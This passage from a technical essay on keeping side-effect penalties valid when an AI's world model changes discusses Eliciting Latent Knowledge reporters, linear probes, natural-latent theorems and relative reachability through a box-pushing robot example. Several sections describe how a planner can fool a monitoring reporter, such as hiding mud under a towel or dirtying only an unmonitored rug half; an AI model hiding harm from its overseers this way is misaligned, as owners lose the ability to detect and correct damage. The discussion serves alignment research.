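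Some rescues are more complicated. If the species had valued the "heat" of chili peppers together with that of fireplaces, it would have to decide whether to keep valuing both underlying things. If it had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric and had come to value the fluid, the closest match in the new physics might be electricity, which it would make little sense to protect. Arbital suggests going back to what people valued before they adopted the false theory and starting again from there.

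The learned penalty on pushing a box over a certain surface is a little like caloric. The robot adopted it because people complained about dirt. Suppose a new model describes floors by their friction instead of their material. The closest match to the old penalty would then be one on pushing boxes over high-friction floors, but a designer who checked the original complaints would see that they were about dirt. This is another reason to keep raw training records, as Armstrong recommends. It is less clear how far back the designer should trace the reasons for a penalty. The owners may object to dirt because of what their guests will think, and a designer who bases the penalty on that concern will protect only the parts of the rug that guests can see. Arbital leaves open which explicit beliefs a rescue should preserve when no factual mistake produced them.

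### A reporter for the new model

None of this explains how to find dirt inside a large neural network. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers training another network to do it. Its example is a vault that protects a diamond. A *predictor* takes in camera images and a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. A planner then searches for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of those plans would swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predictor must represent this somehow to predict the video correctly. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter* that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map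 between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

For the box-pushing robot, the question would be "Is the rug dirty?" Designers would collect cases that people can judge from the video and train the reporter to give the same answers. If the world model later changed, they could train a new reporter on the same cases, without needing a map from the old model or a variable called "dirty" in the new one.

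The problem is that at least two kinds of reporter fit the training answers. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor records what is at each point in the room, the translator checks the points on the rug for soil. A *human simulator* uses only the predicted video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

| Case | Actual state of the rug | Direct translator | Human simulator |
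|---|---|---|---|
| Mud in plain view (training) | dirty | dirty | dirty |
| Spotless rug, clear view (training) | clean | clean | clean |
| Mud under a towel | dirty | dirty | clean |
| Clean rug with a brown shadow | clean | clean | dirty |

Both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't favor either one. If people mislabel even one case, the human simulator fits better because it reproduces their mistake.

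### Better labels and simpler reporters

Christiano and colleagues test proposals by argument and report no experiments. One side suggests a training method, and the other imagines a situation in which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible failure is enough to reject the method.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" first considers improving the labels. A person could secretly tamper with the vault and then label the case, so that a reporter simulating an ordinary observer would get it wrong. In the house example, the owners could hide mud under towels. But a reporter could still do well by simulating an observer who checks for every trick people might think of. That reporter would miss tricks that depend on facts no person knows. AI assistants could teach people more of those facts, but producing knowledge that people can understand may take far more computation than training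 a network that just predicts well. If people instead adopted the best predictive model, it might not contain anything they recognized as a diamond, and then they couldn't label the cases.

These objections are weaker for rugs than for vaults, because owners can lift the sofa, touch the fibers or send a sample to a laboratory. Few ways of dirtying a rug would escape all of these checks. The worst case matters more for side effects that people can't inspect, such as slow chemical damage that nobody has yet traced to its cause.

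Christiano and colleagues then look for a property of the reporter itself that would favor direct translation. They consider rewarding simplicity, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But the human simulator's size doesn't depend on the predictor, while the direct translator has to grow as the predictor gets more detailed. The translator needs one rule if the predictor has a variable for dirt, more if it represents 100 patches of soil, and many more if it represents molecules. A preference for simple reporters can therefore work at first and then favor the human simulator after enough refinements of the world model.

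They think rewarding speed is more promising, because the translator can reuse what the predictor has already computed. This helps only if the training cases are hard enough to make simulating a person slow. They also consider penalizing a reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, such as the finished video. But what people will believe can sometimes be settled before what is true. For example, once the robot has laid a towel on the rug, the owners are certain to see no mark, whether or not the box later leaves one under the towel.

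Designers could also penalize reporters that work with other predictors. A human simulator needs only the predicted video, so it works with many different predictors, while a translator depends on the details of one. A bad reporter could avoid the penalty by memorizing its own predictor and giving nonsensical answers for any other. Still, the proposal suggests a warning sign for when designers replace the world model with a very different one. If the old reporter gives plausible answers without retraining, it may be basing them on the predicted video.

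The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another bad reporter that defeats a group of later proposals. This reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations that a person would consider possible given the video. Its answers depend on the internal state without revealing what that state represents. In 2021, Christiano estimated a roughly 50% chance that a solution exists for the worst case.

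### Two questions for every plan

Christiano and colleagues want answers about what will happen. A side-effect penalty also needs an answer about what would have happened otherwise. Let *z*_π be the predictor's internal state for a plan π and *z*₀ its state for doing nothing, and let *r* be 1 if the reporter answers "dirty" and 0 if it answers "clean". A penalty for making the rug dirty is then

$$\text{penalty}(\pi)=\lambda\cdot\max\{0,\ r(z_\pi)-r(z_0)\}$$

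After the job, the owners can check the first answer by looking under the towel, but they can't check the second because the robot did not stay idle. Christiano and colleagues raise a related doubt about whether it is reasonable to ask an AI what would follow from actions it might take later. They consider the request plausible only because any agent that plans far ahead has to consider such possibilities anyway.

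An error about the baseline also does more damage than an error about one route. If the reporter is wrong about one route, the robot may wrongly choose it. But every route is compared with the same inaction baseline, so if the reporter wrongly answers that the rug would have been dirty anyway, the penalty disappears for every route and the robot crosses the rug.

The owners could leave the robot switched off on randomly chosen days and inspect the rug each evening. That would measure how accurate the reporter is about idle days in general, but not about any day on which the robot worked. It also wouldn't distinguish a direct translator from a human simulator, because both would usually be right when the robot had done nothing to hide the rug's condition.

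They differ when the planner starts to search. The frozen model discussed earlier missed dirty routes at random, whereas a human simulator misses every plan that hides the dirt well enough. Suppose the detour takes 14 steps, the route over the rug takes 8, and hiding the mark takes another 4 (invented numbers again). With a penalty of 2, the robot crosses the rug and leaves the mark visible, for a total of 10. With a penalty of 5, that total would be 13, so the robot hides the mark instead, for a total of 12. Raising the penalty further never makes the robot take the detour, because the penalty doesn't apply to a hidden mark.

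The owners could find the towel, label the case "dirty" and retrain the reporter, but the planner would then search for a hiding place that the new reporter misses. Christiano and colleagues make a similar objection to adding more cameras, which may work for a while but leaves people competing with a system that searches for ways to fool them.

### Whether borderline cases have a true answer

So far, the rug has been either clean or dirty, and the only difficulty was getting the reporter to give the right answer. The online essay *Implications of automated ontology identification* asks what would follow if designers solved that problem completely. It imagines a method that takes a yes/no question, a set of easy cases that people have labeled without error, and a predictor whose internal state contains what is needed. The method returns a reporter with two guarantees:

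- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- It answers "yes" for at least one case outside the easy set.

Designers could build on the second guarantee by applying the method repeatedly. They would add the newly answered cases to the easy set, train another predictor and run the method again. The enlarged set would contain no errors, because every "yes" is certain to be right. If they could always find another suitable predictor, the process could stop only when the method answered every case correctly.

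The essay calls this result absurd. When people meet something unfamiliar, they adjust their concepts to suit their goals. For instance, the organizers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones, and then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local license. They could have put that pilot in either group, depending on why they cared about licenses. A method that extended human concepts to every case would need information about what people value, but its training set contained only factual questions. A method that recognized when to stop extending them would need the same information. The essay therefore argues that probably neither method exists, but doesn't prove this.

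Several readers objected that repetition can't create information that the original cases lack. Someone replied in the discussion that the original cases might already contain enough information, and that the repetitions only work it out. One reader made the objection more precise, arguing that if two situations have identical easy cases but different right answers to some new case, a reporter that must never be wrong has to decline that case in both. The stain under the sofa is such a case, because the three rules for "dirty" agree on the training cases but disagree on the stain. The essay's defender answered that the same argument would rule out ordinary machine learning, which can tell cats from dogs. But the argument applies only to a reporter that must never be wrong, and an ordinary classifier has no such guarantee.

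Other readers questioned the repetition itself. A method could satisfy the second guarantee with trivial gains, such as answering for the same text with one more space at the end, and never reach the interesting cases. Small errors would also accumulate. One reader calculated that if 1 addition in 1,024 were wrong, the chance of doing about half a million additions without an error would be around 10⁻²²³. The process treats a reporter's guesses as if people had supplied them. An intermediate model can hide an ambiguity in Armstrong's example in the same way.

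The main dispute was whether a true boundary exists. Two readers pointed out that the essay begins with questions that have objective answers but later draws conclusions about cases where the question has no clear meaning. One suggested that a reporter could answer "ambiguous" in those cases, so that a planner could choose plans for which the answer was clear.

The reply was that recognizing ambiguity also requires knowing what people value. Suppose a surgical robot can turn a dog into its exact mirror image. The dog would seem healthy but would starve because its body couldn't use any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would do no harm. A reporter that had learned to ignore changes of position and orientation would need some reason to ignore mirroring for diamonds but not for dogs. Another reader agreed that such cases exist but thought some extensions of the training set, such as its logical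 consequences, are certainly safe.

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to questions with unambiguous answers. They also reduce borderline cases by asking about causes. If someone secretly swaps a chair for an identical one piece by piece, people may disagree about whether it is the same chair, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the way it does because nothing happened to it. Likewise, a robot might replace a stained rug with an identical new one. The correct answer to "Is the rug dirty?" would then be "no", which is useless, but asking "Does the rug look clean because nothing soiled it?" would reveal the problem.

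They hope that questions of this kind are enough to keep people safe, because if it is ever unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. This reasoning applies poorly to side effects, because a penalty covers small everyday changes, where unclear cases such as a faint stain are ordinary.

A penalty also complicates the advice to be cautious, because the cautious answer is different for the outcome and the baseline. To avoid missing harm, designers have to count a reporter's "ambiguous" answer as dirty for the outcome but clean for the baseline. If the rug has a faint layer of dust whatever the robot does, both answers may be ambiguous, and every plan receives the same penalty. The robot then has no reason to take the detour, so it pushes its box across the rug and adds mud to the dust. Designers could avoid this by asking the reporter whether the rug is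 dirtier than in the baseline, but they would need training cases in which people compared two rugs.

### Reading answers from a model's activations

The simplest reporter in current experiments is a *linear probe*, which takes a fixed weighted sum of a language model's internal activations and uses the total as its answer. Early work suggested that such probes might find what a model represents as true without labels. A 2022 method called contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite get confident and opposite scores. In 2023, researchers showed that CCS could instead find a direction that tracks whether a character mentioned in the prompt agreed with the statement.

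*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) later reported encouraging results with a different technique, which searches for labels that are consistent with one another according to the model and then trains the model on them. The technique did as well as training on correct labels when tested on a set of mathematics problems and a set of questions about common misconceptions. A version of the assistant Claude 4 Sonnet trained this way, without human labels, scored about as well on average as one trained with them. Because the technique retrains the model instead of reading its activations, it provides only indirect evidence about reporters.

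In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual test sets make such methods look better than they are. They trained one probe on easy labeled statements that one number is larger than another, then applied it to harder tasks. They compared it with CCS and other probes trained without labels, and with several ways of prompting the model. They tested the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

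In one test, Canavan and colleagues took school mathematics problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and added a distracting feature to one of the two solutions at random. When the prompt said that a character agreed with that solution, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2. The most damaging feature was a character's opinion, and opinions are what a human simulator would track. The experiment shows that opinions can interfere with reading out the truth, but not that the probes had become human simulators.

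A test on political statements showed a clearer failure. Each statement had one label for factual accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning. When the prompt asked about accuracy, nearly every method still gave answers that matched the political labels better. Only a group of methods that combined many unsupervised probes avoided this. Similarly, a probe for "Is the rug dirty?" might pick up whatever the model represents most strongly about the scene.

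In the test closest to a side-effect penalty, the probes had to separate malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. On the larger model, the probe trained on number comparisons reached an AUC of 0.87, even though the two tasks have little in common. On the smaller model it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 there when half of its unlabeled examples were malicious. When 99% or all of the unlabeled examples were safe, no method that used them exceeded 0.75 on either model. A household robot would also have mostly safe examples, so labels for a few easy cases may help its designers more than a large unlabeled record. Even an AUC of 0.87 means that the probe ranked the malicious sequence as safer in about 13% of pairs of one malicious and one safe sequence, and these tests didn't include a planner searching for such cases.

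A probe's performance also depends on how designers prompt the model and label its answers. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) studied probes that estimate whether a language model's answer is correct. Asking two models to reason before answering didn't make their answers less accurate, but it could substantially change how well a probe separated right answers from wrong ones. Probes were generally weakest when the prompt asked for a medium amount of reasoning. The best training labels came from another language model that judged each answer's meaning, and labels based on matching words did worse. A reporter may therefore need retesting when the prompt changes, even if the world model stays the same.

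In a final test that bears on the dispute about borderline cases, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to happen, which have no agreed truth value. A good method would give the political claims middling scores and keep its extreme scores for the mathematics. Some methods separated right solutions from wrong ones with an AUC above 0.8, but every method that used no labels for the hard task gave the political claims scores about as extreme as those for the mathematics. Combining labeled easy cases with unlabeled hard ones didn't reliably solve the problem. A robot with such a probe would probably get a confident answer about a stain that the owners had never considered, when it needed the answer "ambiguous".

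## Which variables are sure to survive a change of model

We can find a protected variable in the new model only if that model still contains it in some form. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves under what conditions the new model must contain it. The theorems cover a broad class of new models, including ones nobody has built yet.

### Mediation and redundancy

The theorems concern two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Here Alice's model can stand for the old one and Bob's for the new one. Each model contains *observables*, which are variables both agents can observe, and *latents*, which are hidden variables the agent uses to explain the observables. For two observables, *X*₁ and *X*₂, the theorems use three conditions.

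*Agreement on observables* means that both models assign the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂. The agents may use completely different latents and may disagree about other observables.

*Mediation* means that a latent Λ accounts for the whole connection between the observables, so that they are independent once Λ is known:

$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

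The bias of a die is an example. Early rolls help to predict later ones if the bias is unknown, but not if it is known.

*Redundancy* means that each observable alone determines the latent, so that Λ = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂. The color of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph of it, because each patch shows the color.

A *natural latent* satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any sizable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one chunk gives almost no further information about a distant one. The chunks must be large enough and far enough apart, because a single molecule's speed doesn't determine the temperature, and two chunks that touch have more in common than their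 temperature.

### Why only natural latents are safe

Wentworth and Lorell first prove that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Suppose that Λ mediates between *X*₁ and *X*₂, meaning that they are independent once Λ is fixed. Suppose also that another variable Λ′ can be computed from either one alone, as *f*₁(*X*₁) or *f*₂(*X*₂). These two values are then independent once Λ is fixed, but they are also always equal. Two independent quantities can always be equal only if neither varies, so Λ′ cannot vary once Λ is fixed.

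A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it. It is also a mediator, so it is the mediator with the least information. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents for the same observables, each can compute the other's latent from their own, so the two latents differ only in their labels.

The second theorem assumes that the models agree on the observables and that both latents mediate. Alice can then be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. The first theorem proves the "if" part. The "only if" part holds because Bob could use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ as his latent. *X*₁ mediates trivially, because once it is known there is nothing left in it for *X*₂ to predict. If Bob uses it, Alice's latent must be a function of *X*₁ alone. The same argument applies to *X*₂, so her latent must also be a function of *X*₂ alone.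 Together these requirements are the redundancy condition.

A protected variable needs only one part of this, redundancy. It doesn't have to account for everything two halves of a rug share, which may also include the color of the mud. By the first theorem, if the variable is redundant, any mediating latent in the new model determines it. Bob's two choices show that no weaker condition would be enough.

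But exact redundancy is rare. If every state of the left half can occur with every state of the right half, even with a tiny probability, the only variable that both halves always agree on is a constant. So practical uses depend on the approximate version of the theorem.

### Measuring the error in bits

The approximate version measures uncertainty by *entropy*, in bits. The result of a fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit. *H*(Λ′ | *X*₁) is the average uncertainty about Λ′ that remains for someone who knows *X*₁. Let ε_red be the most that remains after seeing either observable alone. Let ε_med be the mediation error, measured by the same Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used, between the actual distribution and one in which the observables are independent given Λ. Then, for two observables,

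$$H(\Lambda' \mid \Lambda) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with Carol, who flips a coin 1,000 times, notes the median result (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often), then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. She initially considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so ε_med is zero. The two medians are nearly always the same, and knowing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the first median. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins that are close to fair, for which either median is plausible. The theorem therefore guarantees that anyone who knows the bias can determine Carol's median with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits. A more careful version of the proof halves this bound to 0.058.

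The error bound gets worse as the number of observables grows. For 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables, because either batch gives a good estimate of the die's bias and a single roll does not.

### Whole rugs and single spots

Let *X*₁ and *X*₂ be the states of the left and right halves of a rug. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rug is dirty on half of all days and that mud covers all of it whenever it gets dirty. Either half then shows whether the rug is dirty, so the variable "rug dirty" is redundant. Every new model that agrees with the old one about the two halves and explains the connection between them must contain the information about whether the rug is dirty.

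Now suppose that the rug is still dirty on half of all days but never has more than one spot, which is equally likely to be on either half. The left half is spotless on 75% of days, and on a third of those days the rug is dirty anyway. Inspecting the left half reduces the average uncertainty about whether the rug is dirty from 1 bit to 0.69 bits. Even with perfect mediation, the bound is 2 × 0.69 = 1.38 bits, which is more than the original 1 bit, so the theorem guarantees nothing. A new model could use the state of the left half as its latent, and "rug dirty" would not be a function of that latent.

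A variable can therefore be translatable in the training situations but not in later ones. A small share of difficult cases would barely change the result of a test. If the rug has spots on 1% of the dirty days and is completely covered in mud on the rest, the uncertainty left by either half is only 0.023 bits, less than in Carol's example. A designer who checked this average would conclude that "rug dirty" was safe.

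The online post *A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* gives a theorem that suggests a better check. If a latent over a weighted mixture of distributions stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural for each distribution in the mixture. The post's example is a weighted average of several models of share prices, one of which returns random numbers. A latent for "market conditions" might look natural under the usual weights, but it would fail once that model received more weight. For the rug, the check would give more weight to the days with single spots, and the error would rise from 0.023 bits toward 0.69.

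Redundancy also creates an ambiguity that a planner can exploit. If mud has always covered the whole rug, a penalty that depends on only one half has always been correct, whichever half it is. Suppose the robot's penalty depends only on the left half, and the robot finds an 8-step route that dirties only the right half. The route carries no penalty, so the robot prefers it to the 11-step detour. The robot's planning has then produced a situation in which the variable is no longer redundant.

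Designers can sometimes restore redundancy by choosing different observables. Wentworth and Lorell mention processes in which one part of the state persists while the rest is scrambled, and they expect the persistent part to be a natural latent between an earlier and a later state. A stain that nobody cleans persists in this way. Let *X*₁ be the whole rug at noon and *X*₂ the whole rug in the evening. Even a single spot can then be read from either, and a new model that explains why the rug looks similar at both times must include the spot. Choosing observables this way doesn't help with harm that disappears before the second observation, such as a loud noise. It also doesn't determine what "dirty" means, because the number of badly soiled patches and the mean soil level both persist from noon to evening. Rules A and B from the earlier example would both be translatable, although they give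 different results for the stain under the sofa.

### A new model that predicts differently

The second theorem assumes that the old and new world models make the same predictions about the chosen observables. An agent usually adopts a new model because it predicts better, but the new model can still satisfy this assumption if it improves only the predictions about other things. For example, a robot could learn a lot of chemistry without changing its predictions about how often the two halves of a rug get dirty. Learning about the family dog would change those predictions, so the assumption would no longer hold.

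Agreement between models is also a stricter requirement than equal accuracy, because two equally accurate models can make different predictions. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) compared pairs of neural networks with different training histories. Even when a pair had matching accuracy, the two networks differed on about 3% of individual predictions, and their internal representations remained measurably different.

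*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, an earlier online post on the same theory, identifies a potential weakness in cases where the agents' predictions match only approximately. In the discussion, a reader noted that 50 bits of evidence can turn one of the post's two distributions into the other, and that this can change which latents are natural. Fifty bits is strong evidence, with odds of about 10¹⁵ to 1, but a camera records far more than that in a second. Another reader doubted that this was a fault, arguing that a single clever experiment can decide between two theories of the brain, and that scientists should then describe the brain in different terms. That is a fair defense of natural latents as an account of good concepts, but it does not help a designer whose penalty uses the old terms.

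The first theorem concerns only one distribution over the observables, so designers can avoid part of the problem by using the new model's predictions alone. They can take the old rules for reading "rug dirty" from each half, apply them to situations that the new model predicts, and count how often the two readings differ. If they almost never differ, the variable is still redundant under the new predictions, and any mediating latent in the new model must nearly determine it. This result holds only for the situations in the sample, so designers would have to include the ones that the robot's planner is likely to bring about.

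The theorems also assume that the new model's latents fully explain the connection between the observables, and that both agents divide the world into the same observables. A model that leaves some of the connection unexplained has a larger ε_med, which weakens the guarantee. If the robot gets a new camera, as in de Blanc's unsolved case, designers first have to find observables that both models share.

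### A translation that nobody knows

Even when every condition holds, the theorems show only that some function computes the old variable from the new latents. They don't show how to find that function, and it may be very complicated. Suppose the new model encrypts its latents. Encryption loses no information, so the encrypted latents still mediate, and "rug dirty" is still a function of them, but no one could compute that function without the key. Wentworth and Lorell likewise say that the equivalence of natural latents ensures translation "in principle". The agents must still work out which words refer to which latents.

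The theorems therefore help designers decide which variables to look for, but the reporters and probes described earlier are still needed. When a harm can be described in several ways, a designer has reason to prefer a variable that can be observed in many places or at many times, such as "the house is flooded", over one that depends on a single detail, such as "a screw is missing from the stairs". The missing screw may be just as dangerous, though, and a penalty may not cover it reliably.

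Wentworth and Lorell also give a reason to expect trained systems to use natural latents often. A system that has to predict some observables from others through a narrow channel saves capacity by keeping only the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend on any single input benefits from tracking what many inputs show. They call this an intuitive expectation and do not prove it, so experiments are needed to test whether real models share features that people can translate.

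### Moving probes to larger models

One way to test whether two models share features is to fit a simple map between their internal activations and use it to move a probe from one model to the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) did this for pairs of smaller and larger models from the same family in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They ran both models on ordinary internet text and, for each direction, fitted an affine map, which multiplies the activations by a matrix and adds a constant.

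For a penalty, translating from the larger model to the smaller one matters most, because it would let an old probe read a new model. Chen and colleagues translated the larger model's activations into the smaller model's space and had the smaller model finish predicting the next word. The smaller model's loss was 8.3% higher than with its own activations for Gemma-2 models of 9 and 2 billion parameters, 9.1% higher for two GPT-2 models, and 17% higher for two Pythia models. Averaged over eight classification tasks in the Pythia pair, probes trained on the smaller model were about as accurate on the larger model's translated activations as probes trained on the larger model itself.

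Some features transfer much better than others, which the averages don't show. Chen and colleagues also moved *steering vectors*, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. These vectors were meant to make Gemma answer in another language. They worked well for some languages and poorly for others, with few cases in between, and tended to work better for more common languages. In the GPT-2 pair, features for sentence structure transferred fairly consistently, while features for meaning tended to transfer either very well or very badly. "Rug dirty" is a feature for meaning, so a good average does not show that it has survived.

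Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models may use much of their extra capacity for increasingly specific meanings, a refinement like splitting "dirty" into many patches. *VERS* (2026) gives related evidence from a wider range of model sizes. Its system describes the activations of a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters in words, then rebuilds them from the description. The rebuilt activations captured 63% of the variation in the originals. When a linear map connected the same system to Qwen3 models with 8 and 30 billion parameters, the share fell to between 33% and 39%, and the descriptions contained little that was specific to the larger model. A steering direction from the small model still shortened the reasoning of every model tested, up to 235 billion parameters. An old concept can evidently keep working in a much larger model even when the old system for reading activations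 misses most of what is new there.

All these pairs belong to one family. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, moved probes between models from three developers: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. Some probes predict whether an answer is true, and others whether a review is positive. The researchers fitted affine maps to move the probes, using 12,800 neutral texts without labels for either concept.

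| What moved between the models | Share of the target model's own result that remained |
|---|---|
| Probes, by AUC above chance | 81–91% |
| Probes, by separation between the two groups | 65–79% |
| Steering vectors, by effect on behavior | 44–93% |

AUC above chance is the AUC minus 0.5. For example, if a model's own probe has an AUC of 0.97, a transferred probe that keeps 85% of the above-chance part has an AUC of about 0.90. The second row is a stricter measure, because AUC hardly changes when two groups are already far apart.

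These results are more encouraging than those for image search, where a new encoder from a different model was useless with the old vectors unless specially trained. Much of the difference comes from using a fitted map. This also partly answers the objection that no one knows the translation, since Sadeghi and Becker found a usable one without giving the map any information about what truth or sentiment was. But the maps explained only 13% to 47% of the variation in activations for texts about these concepts, compared with 48% to 70% for neutral text. A designer who tested a map only on everyday scenes would therefore overestimate how well it translates the scenes that matter to the penalty.

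Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, had much less success with a different concept. They trained probes to predict whether a language model would solve a reasoning problem, then applied them to other models. The transferred probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions the probes relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of the models' answers, so the models made little use of that information. None of these experiments included a planner that searched for the transferred probe's mistakes.

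### Shared features or shared data

In 2024, Huh and co-authors proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their internal representations converge on a common statistical model of reality. If the hypothesis were right, a protected variable that corresponded to something real would become easier to find in each new model. Later work has weakened the evidence for it.

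*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that two common practices make larger models look more alike than they are. Many similarity scores rise with the number of dimensions, even for unrelated representations. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, which favors deeper models because they offer more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the inputs of one model to remove any real correspondence, then measured how similar the models still appeared. After the correction, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched in which inputs were close neighbors, but not in how far apart the inputs were. Two models might therefore both represent one muddy rug as similar to another but differ in the distance between a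 faintly dusty rug and a clean one, and a penalty with a threshold depends on that distance.

Usama and Chang found that language models with random weights averaged 0.864 on a similarity score with a maximum of 1, while trained models averaged 0.612. A high score can therefore come from the models' design rather than from anything they have learned about the world.

Critics of the hypothesis also attribute some of the remaining convergence to the training data. Today's models learn from photographs that people chose to take and texts that people chose to write, and many use the same collections from the internet. Such data would likely produce similar models whether or not reality has a single best description. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and decided where to point them. On this view, a model trained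 mainly on simulations of quantum physics might have nothing that corresponds to a rug.

A controlled experiment supports part of this explanation. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models and varied how much training data they shared. Models that shared more data generally had more similar representations. To separate the effect of the task from that of the data, the researchers also trained pairs of models on the same pictures of colored shapes and digits but with different labels, such as the shape for one model and the digit for the other. Models whose labels overlapped more were more similar. The relationship between overlap and similarity, measured by mutual information, was 0.360 for shared data, 0.566 for shared tasks and 0.747 for both together. The researchers could not test models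 as large as those companies now release.

*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026), which defends convergence, concedes that today's large models cannot be trained on completely independent data, and that how to separate the effect of shared data from that of a shared world remains an open question. It points out that vision and language models align even though one kind learns from pictures and the other from text, but critics would reply that people produced both the pictures and the text.

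A designer can expect the same thing under either explanation as long as each new model learns from similar human data. But if convergence comes from the data, a robot whose next model learns mostly from its own sensors or in a simulator may lose features that every earlier model had.

Scientific models can help test whether representations converge because models describe the same world, since their data depend less on what people choose to photograph or write about. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Models that receive a molecule as a string of characters had representations significantly similar to those of models that receive atomic positions, and models that predicted energies more accurately had representations more similar to those of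 the best model. This supports a shared world as part of the explanation, although training data still influenced the representations more than model design did.

On unfamiliar inputs, the similarity had a different cause. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave models trained on materials a set of very different molecules, nearly all the models produced almost the same representation, which contained little information. The models agreed because they had all lost the distinctions that mattered. A household robot's old and new models could likewise agree about an unfamiliar kind of floor because neither represents whether it is dirty.

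## Whether penalties that name no protected feature avoid the problem

Every remedy described so far has to keep "rug dirty" readable, translate it or find it again. Two well-known penalties use no protected variable, so designers have none to lose. They discourage an agent from losing or gaining options, on the theory that most serious harm makes something impossible that was possible before. But the agent still calculates both penalties with its world model, so a change of model can alter the result.

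### Counting the states an agent has put out of reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from how easily an agent can get from one state *x* to another state *y*:

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

Here *N*_π is the number of steps the journey takes under a policy π (a rule for choosing actions), and γ*ᵣ* is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ*ᵣ* is 1, *R* is simply the best achievable probability of ever arriving. *Relative reachability* then compares the actual state *s_t* with the baseline state *s′_t*:

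$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

This is the average loss of reachability over all the states in the model. Gains don't offset losses.

An older kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, so it penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compare it with relative reachability in a gridworld, a small simulated world of squares, where a box blocks the agent's way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it has to stay. A slightly longer route pushes it to a place where the agent can still move it. Neither push is strictly reversible, because the agent ends up on the other side of the box, so the older penalty is the same for both and the agent takes the shortest route. Relative reachability penalizes the corner more, because every state with the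 box elsewhere becomes unreachable, so the agent takes the longer route without needing a rule about boxes in corners.

### How splitting a state changes the penalty

The average gives every state the same weight, so it depends on how finely the model divides the world. Suppose a robot's model has four states: the robot is on the near or far side of the room, and the rug is clean or permanently dirty. The robot can reach all four states until it dirties the rug, after which it can reach only the two with a dirty rug. With γ*ᵣ* = 1, the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5.

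A new model might record which of ten cushions covers the stain when the robot is on the far side. This splits one of the dirty states into ten, all of which the robot can still reach by swapping cushions. It has lost 2 of the 13 states, so the penalty falls to about 0.15. Another new model might instead distinguish ten patterns that vacuuming leaves in a clean rug, again only when the robot is on the far side. This splits one of the lost states into ten, so the robot has lost 11 of the 13 states and the penalty rises to about 0.85, even though the damage is the same in all three models.

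These differences are large enough to change the robot's route. In the earlier invented example, the route over the rug takes 8 steps and the route around it takes 11. With λ set to 10 and a stepwise baseline, the penalty in the old model is 5, so the robot goes around. With the cushions, the penalty is about 1.5, so the robot crosses the rug. With the vacuuming patterns, it is about 8.5, so the robot would go around even if that route took 16 steps.

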